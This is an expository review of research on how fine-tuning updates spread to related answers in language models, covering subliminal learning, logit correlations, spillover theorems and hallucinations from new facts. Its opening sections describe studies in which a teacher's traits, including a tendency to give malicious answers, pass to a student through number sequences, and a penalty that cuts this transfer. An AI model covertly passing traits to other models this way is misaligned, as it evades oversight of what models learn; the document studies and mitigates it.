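*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al.) traces the signal to "divergence tokens", the points in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. If so, these points would matter more than frequent linked numbers.

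*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* gives an explanation that doesn't depend on individual tokens. In two open models, adding a single vector to the internal activations had nearly the same effect as instructing the teacher to love owls, and fine-tuning taught the student a similar vector. Such a vector can change the query for many prompts at once, so "owl" could become more likely even if its key had nothing in common with the numbers' keys.

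In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice questions passed to the student in seven of eight models. The shifts ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. This result is harder to explain by similar keys. If the letters' keys are as similar in these models as in Llama 3, anything that spreads by similarity should make the other letters more likely too, and do little to favour one.

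### Small pushes that add up

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied in more detail how much a single training step contributes to this transfer. They scored number sequences by how much more probability a model assigned them when instructed to have the trait, such as loving owls, than when given neutral instructions. They predicted that training on high-scoring sequences would move the student toward the trait.

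A sequence's score only weakly predicted the movement it caused in a single step. The correlation between the two was between 0.05 and 0.27 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Liu and colleagues then sorted the sequences into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average score and its student's total movement was between 0.77 and 0.85.

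They conclude that weak effects accumulate. This is plausible, but the two sets of correlations aren't directly comparable. Averaging over a group removes much of the variation between sequences, so the correlation would rise even if each step's effect stayed the same. A correlation of 0.8 from only ten students is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95.

They got stronger evidence by adding a penalty that applied whenever the student moved too far in the direction of the trait. In one experiment, the teacher tended to give malicious answers, and the penalty cut the student's share of such answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. Movement in that direction therefore seems to cause much of the transfer.

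Liu and colleagues approximate the log-probability of a whole response as the dot product of an instruction vector and a response vector. This resembles how the output layer predicts the next token, with the response vector in place of a single token's key. A sequence of numbers and a statement about owls could therefore have similar vectors even if none of their tokens have similar keys, and training on one would then raise the probability of the other.

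## How a learned fact changes answers to related questions

When a model learns that someone lives in Paris, it should also become more likely to answer "France" when asked for that person's country. It is useful for a training step to spread in this way because the second answer follows from the first. In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) examined when an update makes the right related answer more likely and when it favors a wrong one.

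### Predicting one answer from another

They paired prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of", and gave Llama 3 models about 10,000 different words as X. Most of the words, such as "Lit", don't name anyone whose home the model could know. For each word, they recorded the logits of 242 cities after the first prompt and of 128 countries after the second. They then looked for a matrix W and a list of constants b that turn one set of logits into the other:

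z_country(X) ≈ W z_city(X) + b

W has one row per country and one column per city. Each weight is the predicted change in one country's logit when one city's logit rises by 1 and the other cities' logits stay the same. Peng and colleagues fitted W and b on half of the words and tested them on the other half. For each country, they fitted only 243 numbers from about 5,000 words, so a good result on the test half isn't just luck.

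They judged W in two ways:

- Correlation measures how well W predicts the logits. For each country, they correlated its predicted and actual logits across the test words, then averaged over the countries. For city to country, the result was 0.89.
- Precision measures whether the largest weights link the right pairs. For 42% of cities, the largest weight went to the city's own country.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee high precision. If the logits of many cities rise and fall together, several sets of weights can predict the countries almost equally well, and the fit may produce a set whose individual weights make little sense. For example, Seattle's largest weight is for Uruguay.

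W can predict where an update will go if the same W and b still hold after a training step. Subtracting the equation before the step from the equation after it removes b:

Δz_country(X) ≈ W Δz_city(X)

If training raised only the logit of "Indianapolis", the countries' logits would change in proportion to the weights in that city's column. Actual training steps also change other cities' logits, so the change in each country's logit is the sum of the effects from all the cities.

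W could change during fine-tuning, so Peng and colleagues tested whether it does. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on single facts and found a correlation of 0.79 between the gradients of the country logits and those that W predicted from the city logits. A W fitted on llama-3-8b also worked on llama-3-8b-instruct, as expected if further training hardly changes the keys.

### High correlation with wrong results

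Peng and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 3B on one fact at a time and checked whether its answer to the related prompt became correct. In the table, precision is the share of trained answers whose largest weight is on a correct related answer.

| Trained → related answer | Logit correlation | Gradient correlation | Precision | Updates that carry over correctly | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
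| City → country | 0.89 | 0.79 | 42% | 53.70% | 0.78% |
| City in English → in Spanish | 0.70 | 0.79 | 91% | 39.10% | 0.41% |
| City in English → in Chinese | 0.58 | 0.46 | 10% | 2.49% | 0.41% |
| Chief executive → company | 0.55 | 0.47 | 9% | 4.34% | 1.00% |
| Fruit of the same colour → colour | 0.48 | 0.46 | 25% | 11.60% | 6.67% |
| X+1 → X+2 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0% | 0.00% | 9.09% |
| X+1 → X×2 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 10% | 8.18% | 9.09% |

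Random guessing among 128 countries would be right 0.78% of the time, but that baseline is too easy to beat. Models don't guess evenly, and the list of cities includes at least 15 American ones, so a model that always answered "USA" would do much better. The share of answers already right before training would be a better comparison, though 53.70% is probably far above any such baseline.

The sums show how a strong correlation can lead to wrong answers. If X+1 is 3, then X+2 is 4. But W links each number most strongly to itself, so learning "3" for X+1 also makes the model more likely to answer "3" for X+2. This systematic error makes the model do worse than random guessing.

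The two prompts are probably so alike that training on a token after one also raises its probability after the other, as happened with "P" for black and white animals and orange ones. The same effect may also explain why updates carry over from English to Spanish, since many city names, such as "Paris", are the same in both languages. In Chinese the right answer is a different token, and hardly any updates carry over.

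Word fragments, like the sums, showed a high correlation, but their updates did not carry over correctly. For tokens that are complete names, such as "USA", 55.67% of updates carried over correctly. The rate was only 2% for tokens that are one word of a longer name, such as "North" in "North America", and zero for fragments, such as "Br" in "Brunei". Yet the correlation was slightly higher for fragments (0.87) than for complete names (0.85). Peng and colleagues left fragments out of their main tests, so the 53.70% applies to names that fit in one token or begin with a whole word.

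Larger Llama 3 models had more precise weights from city to country, but not from chief executive to company. The smallest model in the study, GPT2-medium, had stronger correlations between unrelated things, such as a person's hobby and their mother's name.

### Indianapolis and Helsinki

When the model learned that a person lived in Indianapolis, it became more likely to place that person in India. The five largest weights from Indianapolis go to India, Indonesia, France, Iraq and the Netherlands; the USA is not among them. "Indianapolis" and "India" begin with the same letters, and Peng and colleagues attribute a similar error, from "Indonesia" to India, to this kind of superficial similarity. Llama 3's key-space clusters also include groups that seem to be based on spelling, such as "lunch" and "laptop".

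A wrong weight is only one way to get a wrong country. The table uses weights that Peng and colleagues report for three places to show what would happen if training raised each place's logit by 10 without changing the others. Karnataka is an Indian state, though their list of cities includes it.

| Trained on | Right country | Rival country |
|---|---|---|
| An American city | USA: −0.05 × 10 = −0.5 | India: 0.15 × 10 = +1.5 |
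| Helsinki | Finland: 0.42 × 10 = +4.2 | Sweden: 0.11 × 10 = +1.1 |
| Karnataka | India: 0.34 × 10 = +3.4 | Rwanda: 0.56 × 10 = +5.6 |

For the American city, the update multiplies the odds of India over the USA by e², or about 7, and the model's answer changed to India.

For Helsinki, the weights are right, and the update raises Finland's logit by 3.1 more than Sweden's. The model still answered "Sweden" because Sweden was much more probable than Finland before the update. A difference of 3.1 logits multiplies Finland's odds against Sweden by about 22, so Sweden stays ahead if it began more than 22 times as probable.

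In the reverse case, Karnataka, the update favoured Rwanda, but the model still answered "India", which had a far higher probability before the update. So some of the 53.70% may be correct because the right country is often mentioned, not because the model had linked it to the city. Errors would then be more common for people from countries that are mentioned less often.

A developer could calculate W before fine-tuning and look for pairs like Indianapolis and India. Peng and colleagues found that updates succeeded more often when the weight on the right pair was higher. The Helsinki and Karnataka examples show that this check would have to include the model's starting probabilities as well as the weights.

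### Replacing the network with one small layer

To find the cause of the correlation, Peng and colleagues replaced nearly everything between Llama 3's input and its output layer with a step that averages the vectors of the input tokens, followed by a single small feed-forward network with no prior training. They kept the pretrained token vectors.

They first trained this model for 1,000 passes over 1,024 pairs of sentences that gave a city and a country for the same X. Next they trained it for 2,000 passes on 128 new examples that gave only the city. Finally, they asked it for the countries in those new examples.

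| What the paired sentences taught | Correct related answers |
|---|---|
| Shanghai, Tokyo, Paris → China, Japan, France | 97.66% |
| Shanghai, Tokyo, Paris → Japan, France, China | 22.66% |
| S, T, P → C, J, F | 36.72% |
| China, France, Canada → Asia, Europe, North | 78.12% |
| Elon, Andy, Tim → Tesla, Amazon, Apple | 58.59% |

If the test used only the three cities listed, random guessing would be right a third of the time, and neither the model with shuffled countries nor the one with single letters did better than that. The capital letters have similar keys in Llama 3, so it makes sense that learning "S" would do little to favour "C" over "J".

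Peng and colleagues conclude that the effect depends heavily on the token vectors. The shuffled test is good evidence for this because the two versions have the same structure and differ only in which names are paired. If "Shanghai" and "China" have similar keys, that similarity makes it harder to train the model to pair Shanghai with Japan.

The test doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the keys from that of the input vectors, which the model uses to read its prompt. The city and country names occur only as answers, which suggests that the effect comes from the keys. But the input vectors for X, "city" and "country" were also pretrained, and they affect how much training on one prompt changes the query for the other. The smaller Llama 3 models also use the same matrix for keys and input vectors.

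A cleaner experiment would use a model with separate matrices, replace only the keys with random vectors, and then replace only the input vectors. Peng and colleagues found similar correlations between logits in Mistral 7B, which has separate matrices, so the correlation doesn't require shared matrices. They didn't repeat the small-network test on Mistral 7B.

Even a clean result would show only that the keys are enough to produce the effect in a tiny network after thousands of passes. The full model has many more layers that could link cities to countries, and it learned from ordinary text instead of matched pairs. Peng and colleagues also point out that models with different designs show similar correlations. But those models learned from similar text, which could explain the similarity just as well as the vectors could.

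### The same bias behind true and false associations

A training step can also link two previously unconnected answers. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models on facts about people with invented names. In one dataset, everyone who lived in a given city spoke that city's language. In others, a person's country determined the programming language they used, or their sport determined their taste in music.

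Each dataset had five such pairs. For 20% of the people, the training data included both halves, such as "lives in Paris" and "speaks French". For the rest, it included only the first half, and the researchers tested whether the model would supply the second. They ranked the expected answer among ten candidates, counting the top rank as 0:

| Model | City → real language | City → wrong language | Country → programming language | Profession → colour | Sport → music |
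|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The models learned the real association almost perfectly. Guessing among the five answers of the right kind would give an average rank of 2, and 17 of the 20 results for invented associations are better than that, some only slightly. Qwen 2 did badly with wrong languages, perhaps because it already linked each city to its real language.

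Huang and colleagues call the invented associations hallucinations. The term is fair if the model applies them to real people, but within the training data they are reasonable guesses. Suppose that, among the people whose details are complete, everyone who lives in France codes in Java and no one else does. A statistician might then guess that Raul, who also lives in France, codes in Java.

To explain why models make these guesses, Huang and colleagues analysed a very small transformer with one attention layer. Its output and value matrices act one after the other, so multiplying them into a single matrix does not change what the model can compute. When the researchers trained both versions, both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two separate matrices correctly answered questions it had not been trained on.

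When many solutions fit the data, gradient descent on one combined matrix tends toward the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Gradient descent on two separate matrices keeps the entries of both small, which favours a product with a small nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This sum is smaller when the rows of the product repeat a few patterns.

A matrix with two people and two answers shows the difference. The data give three of the entries, and x is the strength of the link between Raul and French:

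| | Lives in Paris | Speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about Raul's language. The nuclear norm is √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|), which falls from 2.24 at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where Raul's row is the same as Alice's. The calculation would be the same if the second column were "codes in Java".

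For their small transformer, Huang and colleagues prove that the untrained answer beats every alternative by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

Here m_train is the number of people per pair with both halves in the data, m_test is the number with only the first, and the scale is set so that trained answers lead by at least 1. If 20% of these people have both halves, the guaranteed lead is 0.5. It stays above zero even if only one person has both. With a single combined matrix, the lead over other answers of the same kind is exactly zero.

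The proof for separate matrices holds the attention weights fixed, and nobody has extended it to a model with many layers. But it shows that training can create false associations even when no keys are similar beforehand. Each token in this small transformer starts with its own coordinate, so no two tokens have anything in common. Training then creates something like similar keys, because the output matrix has one row per answer, and the rows for "Paris" and "French" come to respond to the same people.

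### Knowledge that is linear before fine-tuning

Whether new facts spread from one subject to another may depend on how the model already represents those subjects. Mehri and Schütze tested this in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) by giving familiar facts arbitrary new labels. In one case, they labelled places in Europe "crab" and places in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the labels of some places, without explaining the rule, and then asked it for the labels of others. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris would generalise correctly if it answered "crab" for Munich.

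Before fine-tuning, they also measured how easy it was to read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal vector for each place. They reduced each vector to 16 numbers and trained a linear probe on them. For each possible answer, the probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, then picks the answer with the highest sum. They tested the probe on places it hadn't seen.

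Across 70 relations, the new labels generalised better when the probe was more accurate, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were, and how many subjects and answers there were.

Recall alone was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. A model can therefore recall that a place is in Europe but fail to use that fact when it learns something new about European places.

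The high correlations are not very surprising. Fine-tuning on arbitrary labels is much like training a probe with the answers renamed, so both should succeed when subjects with the same answer have similar vectors. The errors therefore provide useful additional evidence. If a model wrongly labelled Munich "zebra", Mehri and Schütze translated this back to "Asia" and checked whether Asia was among the probe's three best guesses for Munich. The wrong answer was among these guesses for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. Most errors remain unexplained, but some follow the model's earlier structure.

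This kind of spread depends on the similarity between the prompts about Paris and Munich, which is the K in the formula for a training step. It doesn't require similar keys, because the token expected for Munich is the same one the model learned for Paris, and the researchers assigned the labels at random. Repeating the experiment on one model with 13 other kinds of label, such as artefacts, gave almost the same correlation each time.

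Linear structure may also make models more likely to answer when they know nothing. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports on four models that were asked about invented people and things. The models made up answers more often, instead of declining, when the relation was more linear. The correlations across 15 relations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84. The study involved no fine-tuning, and the paper doesn't claim to have shown that linearity causes the false answers.

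### When spread is unavoidable

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove in *Local Edits, Global Spillover* that, under certain conditions, fine-tuning a model on a few examples must change its outputs for other inputs. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and its output for an input x is θ · x. We want to raise its output by 1 for a = (1, 0) without changing its output for b = (0.6, 0.8).

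| Change to the parameters | Length of change | Effect on a | Effect on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | +1 | 0 |

Gradient descent on a alone makes the first change, because the gradient from a is zero for the second parameter. A harmless change exists, but it is larger, so a penalty on distance from the original model would favour the harmful one.

For larger models, the theorem gives a lower limit on spillover, which is half the average squared change in outputs on some other set of inputs:

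spillover ≥ c (γ r / σ)²

Here r is the initial error on the training examples, σ is the most that a parameter change of length 1 can alter the outputs on those examples, and c is a positive constant. The overlap, γ, measures the least effect that a change of length 1 along the training examples' gradients can have on the other inputs. If some change along those gradients has no effect on the other inputs, γ is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

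The theorem assumes squared error, not the cross-entropy loss that language models normally use. It also assumes that the model fits the new examples while its parameters stay close to their starting values. Because γ depends on the least harmful direction available, it tends to shrink as the number of examples grows, which weakens the guarantee.

Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on linear models and small neural networks. Spillover grew with the overlap, and penalising movement didn't eliminate it. They haven't tested the idea by fine-tuning a real language model.

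"Spillover" here includes useful changes. The theorem covers a rise in "France" on one prompt after the model learns "Paris" on another, just as it covers a rise in "India" after "Indianapolis". It also applies to models that output a single number, which have no vocabulary and therefore no keys.

### Which explanations need keys

In all of these explanations, gradient descent changes other answers that share structure with the trained one, whether or not that structure reflects a valid inference. Preventing all of these changes would therefore remove useful inferences along with false ones. Keys are central only in the explanation by Peng and colleagues.

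An experimenter could test the role of keys directly by adding an invented city to the vocabulary of a model with separate input and output matrices. Two copies of the model would differ only in the city's key, which would be close to the key of "India" in one copy and equally close to that of "USA" in the other. The experimenter would train both copies on sentences that place people in the new city, then ask each copy for those people's country. If the update spreads through the keys, the two copies' answers should shift toward different countries.

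## When shifted probabilities become false statements

A training step can make a wrong answer more likely without the model ever writing it. The user gets a false statement only if the model outputs the wrong token, continues it into something false, and doesn't correct the mistake afterwards.

### From a wrong token to a false answer

With greedy decoding, the model outputs a wrong token only when that token has the highest score. In the toy model, one training step on "P" makes "Q" slightly more likely, but the model still answers "Panda". How much the logits must shift to change the answer depends on how much more likely the right token was. If the right token has a probability of 99% and a wrong one has 1%, their logits differ by 4.6. At 52% and 48%, they differ by only 0.08, so a tiny shift is enough to reverse their order.

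When a model samples its answers, any increase in a wrong token's probability makes that token more likely to appear. If wrong first tokens hold 1% of the probability, a single answer begins with one of them 1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 50 independent answers does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. If training raises the wrong tokens' share to 2%, that chance becomes 64%. Peng and colleagues measured an average gain of 0.98 points for tokens in the trained token's cluster, which could raise the share from 1% to about 2% if all of it went to wrong tokens.

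Long lists are risky even without sampling. Suppose the toy model has already written "Panda" and cannot repeat it. If "Q" and "Sk" split the probability of "P" in proportion to their own, "Q" rises to 63% and "Sk" to 37%, so greedy decoding writes "Quokka" next. A real model computes a new query after each item, which can change the order. But a long list still uses up the model's highest-ranked answers, so later items come from the middle ranks, where wrong neighbours are more common.

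A model can still give the right answer after a doubtful start. After "S", it can still write "Skunk", but if the first token is already a whole wrong name, there is little room to correct it. Models that reason in writing before they answer have more chances to avoid a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and found one.

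Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every language model gives false statements some probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that such a model must sometimes hallucinate. *Innovation* (2026) gives a strict definition from this line of theory, under which a model hallucinates if it gives any probability to statements absent from its source, such as Wikipedia. By that definition, every model with a softmax hallucinates, whatever its keys. The useful question is how often a model writes false statements, and whether fine-tuning makes them more frequent.

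### New facts and old mistakes

Fine-tuning a model on true facts can make it wrong about other facts it used to know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first sorted questions by how well the model already knew the answers. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers per prompt.

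| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not needed | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not needed | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

So for about one question in six, sampling can find a correct answer that greedy decoding misses. When asked for the occupation of Scott McGrew, a journalist, the model answered "Film director" or "Actor" with greedy decoding, but sampling sometimes gave "Journalist". A wrong answer can therefore rank first even when the model has some knowledge of the right one.

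Gekhman's team then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped after 5 to 10 passes, when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the model had learned everything in the set, they did a lot. A linear formula fitted the results well:

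accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Fitting an unknown fact lowered accuracy slightly more than fitting a known one raised it.

The worst case was a training set containing only unknown facts. On test questions that the original model had always answered correctly, accuracy was 95.6% with early stopping and 55.8% after 50 passes.

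The harm also extended to kinds of question that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its own knowledge doesn't support. Similar keys are a less natural explanation, because learning where places are could make a model worse at saying who founded a company, which requires naming a person rather than a place. But the study didn't examine queries, keys or which wrong answers the model gave, so it can't rule out any of these causes.

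Besides stopping early, a developer can remove the unknown facts or replace their answers with "I don't know". Gekhman's team tried the replacement on a set that was half unknown. Their figures work out as follows for all test questions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, stopped early | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped early | 36% | 22% | 41% |
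| Ordinary answers, 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

The model gives somewhat fewer right answers but avoids most of the wrong ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a false answer would harm the user.

### Which questions suffer

PaLM 2-S was trained on much of the internet, so researchers could not control exactly which facts it had learned. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about one half of this group and kept the other half for testing. They used the remaining 1,000 people as a source of new facts.

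Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, has four sets of direct questions and twelve sets of reasoning problems, such as whether two people studied in the same field. In the experiment below, they replaced all the training examples for one kind of fact with facts about unknown people and left the other three kinds unchanged.

| New kind of fact | Accuracy on that kind, all training facts known | Accuracy on that kind, with new facts | Accuracy on real-world questions, with new facts |
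|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% | 16.8% |
| Subject | 51.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

The model lost more than half its accuracy on the same kind of facts about known people. It also got worse at real-world questions, on which it scored 19.9% when trained only on known facts. Keeping some known facts of the affected kind in the training data considerably reduced the damage. A small set of entirely new facts could therefore do more harm than a larger set that mixed new and known facts.

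Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning problems about unknown people and tested it on rewritten versions to find out what makes the harm spread from one task to another. One original problem asks whether a person's birth year is an odd number. One version changes "odd" to "even", which alters the meaning but hardly any of the words. Another keeps the meaning but asks in different words, whether the year can "be classified under the category of odd values".

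| Wording of test problem | Meaning | Shared tokens | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar | Same | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar | Different | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different | Same | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different | Different | 52% | 5.9% |

Changing the wording from similar to different shrinks the drop by 11 or 12 points, while changing the meaning shrinks it by only 1 or 2. Some of that smaller effect could also come from wording, since the versions with a changed meaning share fewer tokens.

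This suggests that similar queries are the cause, because the vocabulary keys don't depend on the wording. But the study doesn't list the model's errors, so it doesn't show which wrong answers became more likely. Such a list might have revealed an effect of the keys as well, because a wrong birth year is usually another number, and numbers share key-space clusters in Llama 3.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, changed the names in the questions instead. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries thousands of invented places were in. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They made two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with pieces of an identifier.

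Before training, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal vectors for these names were to its vectors for real cities. After teaching the model 10,000 facts of each kind, they measured how much its accuracy on real facts had dropped.

| Names of the new places | Average cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
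| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

After learning a million new facts, the model lost nearly 40 points when the facts used realistic names, but still no more than 4 when they used random identifiers. Limited storage space can't explain the difference, because the model learned a million facts in both cases.

Kaplan and colleagues also argue against a learned habit of guessing as the explanation, since the model got equal practice at answering questions about unknown places with both kinds of name. This argument is weaker, because a model could learn to guess only when a question resembles those it trained on, and "Loc_fcfb46ee" is easy to tell apart from "Milan". Such a habit would also grow stronger as the names became more realistic.

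### Lost facts or blocked recall

A model that stops answering "Italy" for Milan may have lost the fact or may still store it but fail to retrieve it. Dang's team have the better evidence on this, from a remedy they call KnownPatch. They fine-tuned the model on new facts and added a small number of known facts at the end. When the known facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same examples in shuffled order worked less well.

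The patch didn't include the people in the test, so it could not have restored their details if training had erased them. The timing also suggests that the details weren't erased. Most of these experiments used three passes over the data, whereas the researchers used 20 when they wanted the model to learn most of the new facts, so much of the harm seems to come before the model has stored the facts that would supposedly overwrite the old ones.

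Their own explanation is that learning new facts makes the model attend less to the name in the question and more to the words around it. Accuracy and attention to names did fall together. But when they penalised changes to the attention layers' outputs, accuracy on real-world questions improved while attention to names fell even further, so weaker attention to names can't fully explain the drop in accuracy.

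Kaplan's team tested a remedy called self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass and freeze a copy of it. As training continues with the new facts, an extra term in the loss penalises the model whenever its next-token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

They used λ = 1. The table compares this with other methods, after training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts.

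| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts outside the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None | 95.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Penalising changes to the weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model hardly learns any new ones. This suits a developer who only wants to change the model's style or format. Self-distillation protects old facts nearly as well while still teaching the new ones. With it, accuracy on old facts falls about 2 points from its peak instead of 15.

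In the experiment with realistic place names, applying the penalty to only the frozen copy's 76 most likely tokens at each position still cuts the loss of accuracy from about 10 points to 3. Applying it to 76 random tokens has no benefit. The damage therefore seems to come from shifts among a small number of plausible answers. These could include key-space neighbours of the trained answer, but they would also include any other country to which the model assigns a high probability.

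Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on facts the model had only partly learned ("maybe known" facts) from about 64% to 43%. This 21-point drop compares with 13 points for highly known facts, measured in the same way. A larger drop would be expected if small changes in score can change which answer ranks first when the top answers have similar scores.

The benefit was smaller on realistic data. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the model's factual accuracy fell 2.6 points with ordinary fine-tuning and rose 3.1 points with self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, so 2.6 points is about six answers.

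### Similar subjects or similar answers

To explain why similar names cause trouble, Kaplan's team treat the model's factual memory as a single matrix that links each subject to its answer. They use "key" for the subject's internal vector; here the word keeps its meaning of a vocabulary vector, and s stands for the subject's. If the model learns that a new subject has the answer a, the logit of any answer v for an old subject changes by

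Δz_v ≈ η [w_v · (w_a − m)] (s_new · s_old)

This is a simple case of the earlier formula for spread from one prompt to another, with the similarity of the two subjects replacing the matrix K. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece makes the model more likely to place Milan in Greece because the two names have similar vectors. Any country whose key resembles that of "Greece" should also become more likely.

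From this they derive a rule for how likely the model is to forget a fact:

Pr(forget) ≈ g( lead / (η √(S/d)) )

The lead is the gap in logits between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, d is the number of dimensions, and g is a function that falls as its input grows. S is the sum of the squared similarities between the old subject and each new one. Ten thousand new subjects with a similarity of 0.1 give S = 100, and so do a million with a similarity of 0.01.

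We can't use the rule to determine whether similar vocabulary keys matter, because its derivation assumes that these keys point in random directions and so excludes clusters such as the capital letters.

The rule also fits the measurements less well than it first appears to. With an average cosine of 0.45, a million random identifiers give an S of at least 202,500. Ten thousand realistic names can't give more than 10,000, even if every one matched the old subject perfectly. The rule therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. Kaplan's team claim only that the rule puts cases in the right order, but with raw cosines it puts these two in the wrong order. Perhaps all the model's vectors share a large component that one should subtract before measuring similarity.

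In a further experiment, the researchers taught the model a million facts, using real countries, invented country names or random labels as the answers. The table shows the accuracy lost on real facts, in percentage points.

| Names of the new places | Real countries | Invented countries | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic names | 38 | 38 | 41 |
| Random identifiers | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The kind of new answer made almost no difference to the amount of harm. If the harm depended on the new answers having keys similar to those of the old ones, real countries should have done the most damage and random labels the least. This result is the best available evidence against similar keys as the main cause of this kind of forgetting.

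The test isn't conclusive, because nobody measured the keys of the three kinds of answer and all wrong answers were counted alike. Once training has weakened the link between Milan and Italy, the keys could still influence whether the model outputs "Greece" or "Turkey". Similar keys would then have more effect on which wrong answer a model gives than on how often it is wrong.

### A new word in the wrong places

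Fine-tuned models sometimes give a newly learned answer in contexts where it is wrong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, taught models one strange text at a time from a collection of 1,320. One of these texts ends by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also described sand and human skin as "vermilion". It completed a sentence about polluted water by calling the water "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The error comes late in this answer, so a test that checks only first tokens would miss it.

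Sun and colleagues call the effect priming. They measure it by dividing the word's probability after training by its probability before, then averaging over several prompts on the same theme. A high score can mean a rare mistake, since a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% gives a score of 100. But they also sampled text from the trained models, and the word appeared more often.

Priming was strongest when the model had given the word a low probability in the training text before training on it. When that probability was above about one in a thousand, there was very little priming. The pattern also held among 110 texts that all taught the same word, so the word's rarity alone can't explain it. Three exposures, spaced 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce the pattern.

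The most likely route is through similar queries, since the effect was much weaker when a prompt had a different theme, such as countries instead of colours. Changes to the trained word's own key could also contribute, by making the word slightly more probable in almost every context. The study didn't separate the two, and its researchers write that they don't know the mechanism. It also didn't track words like "scarlet", whose keys may resemble that of "vermilion", so it isn't evidence that training on a word raises the probability of words with similar keys.

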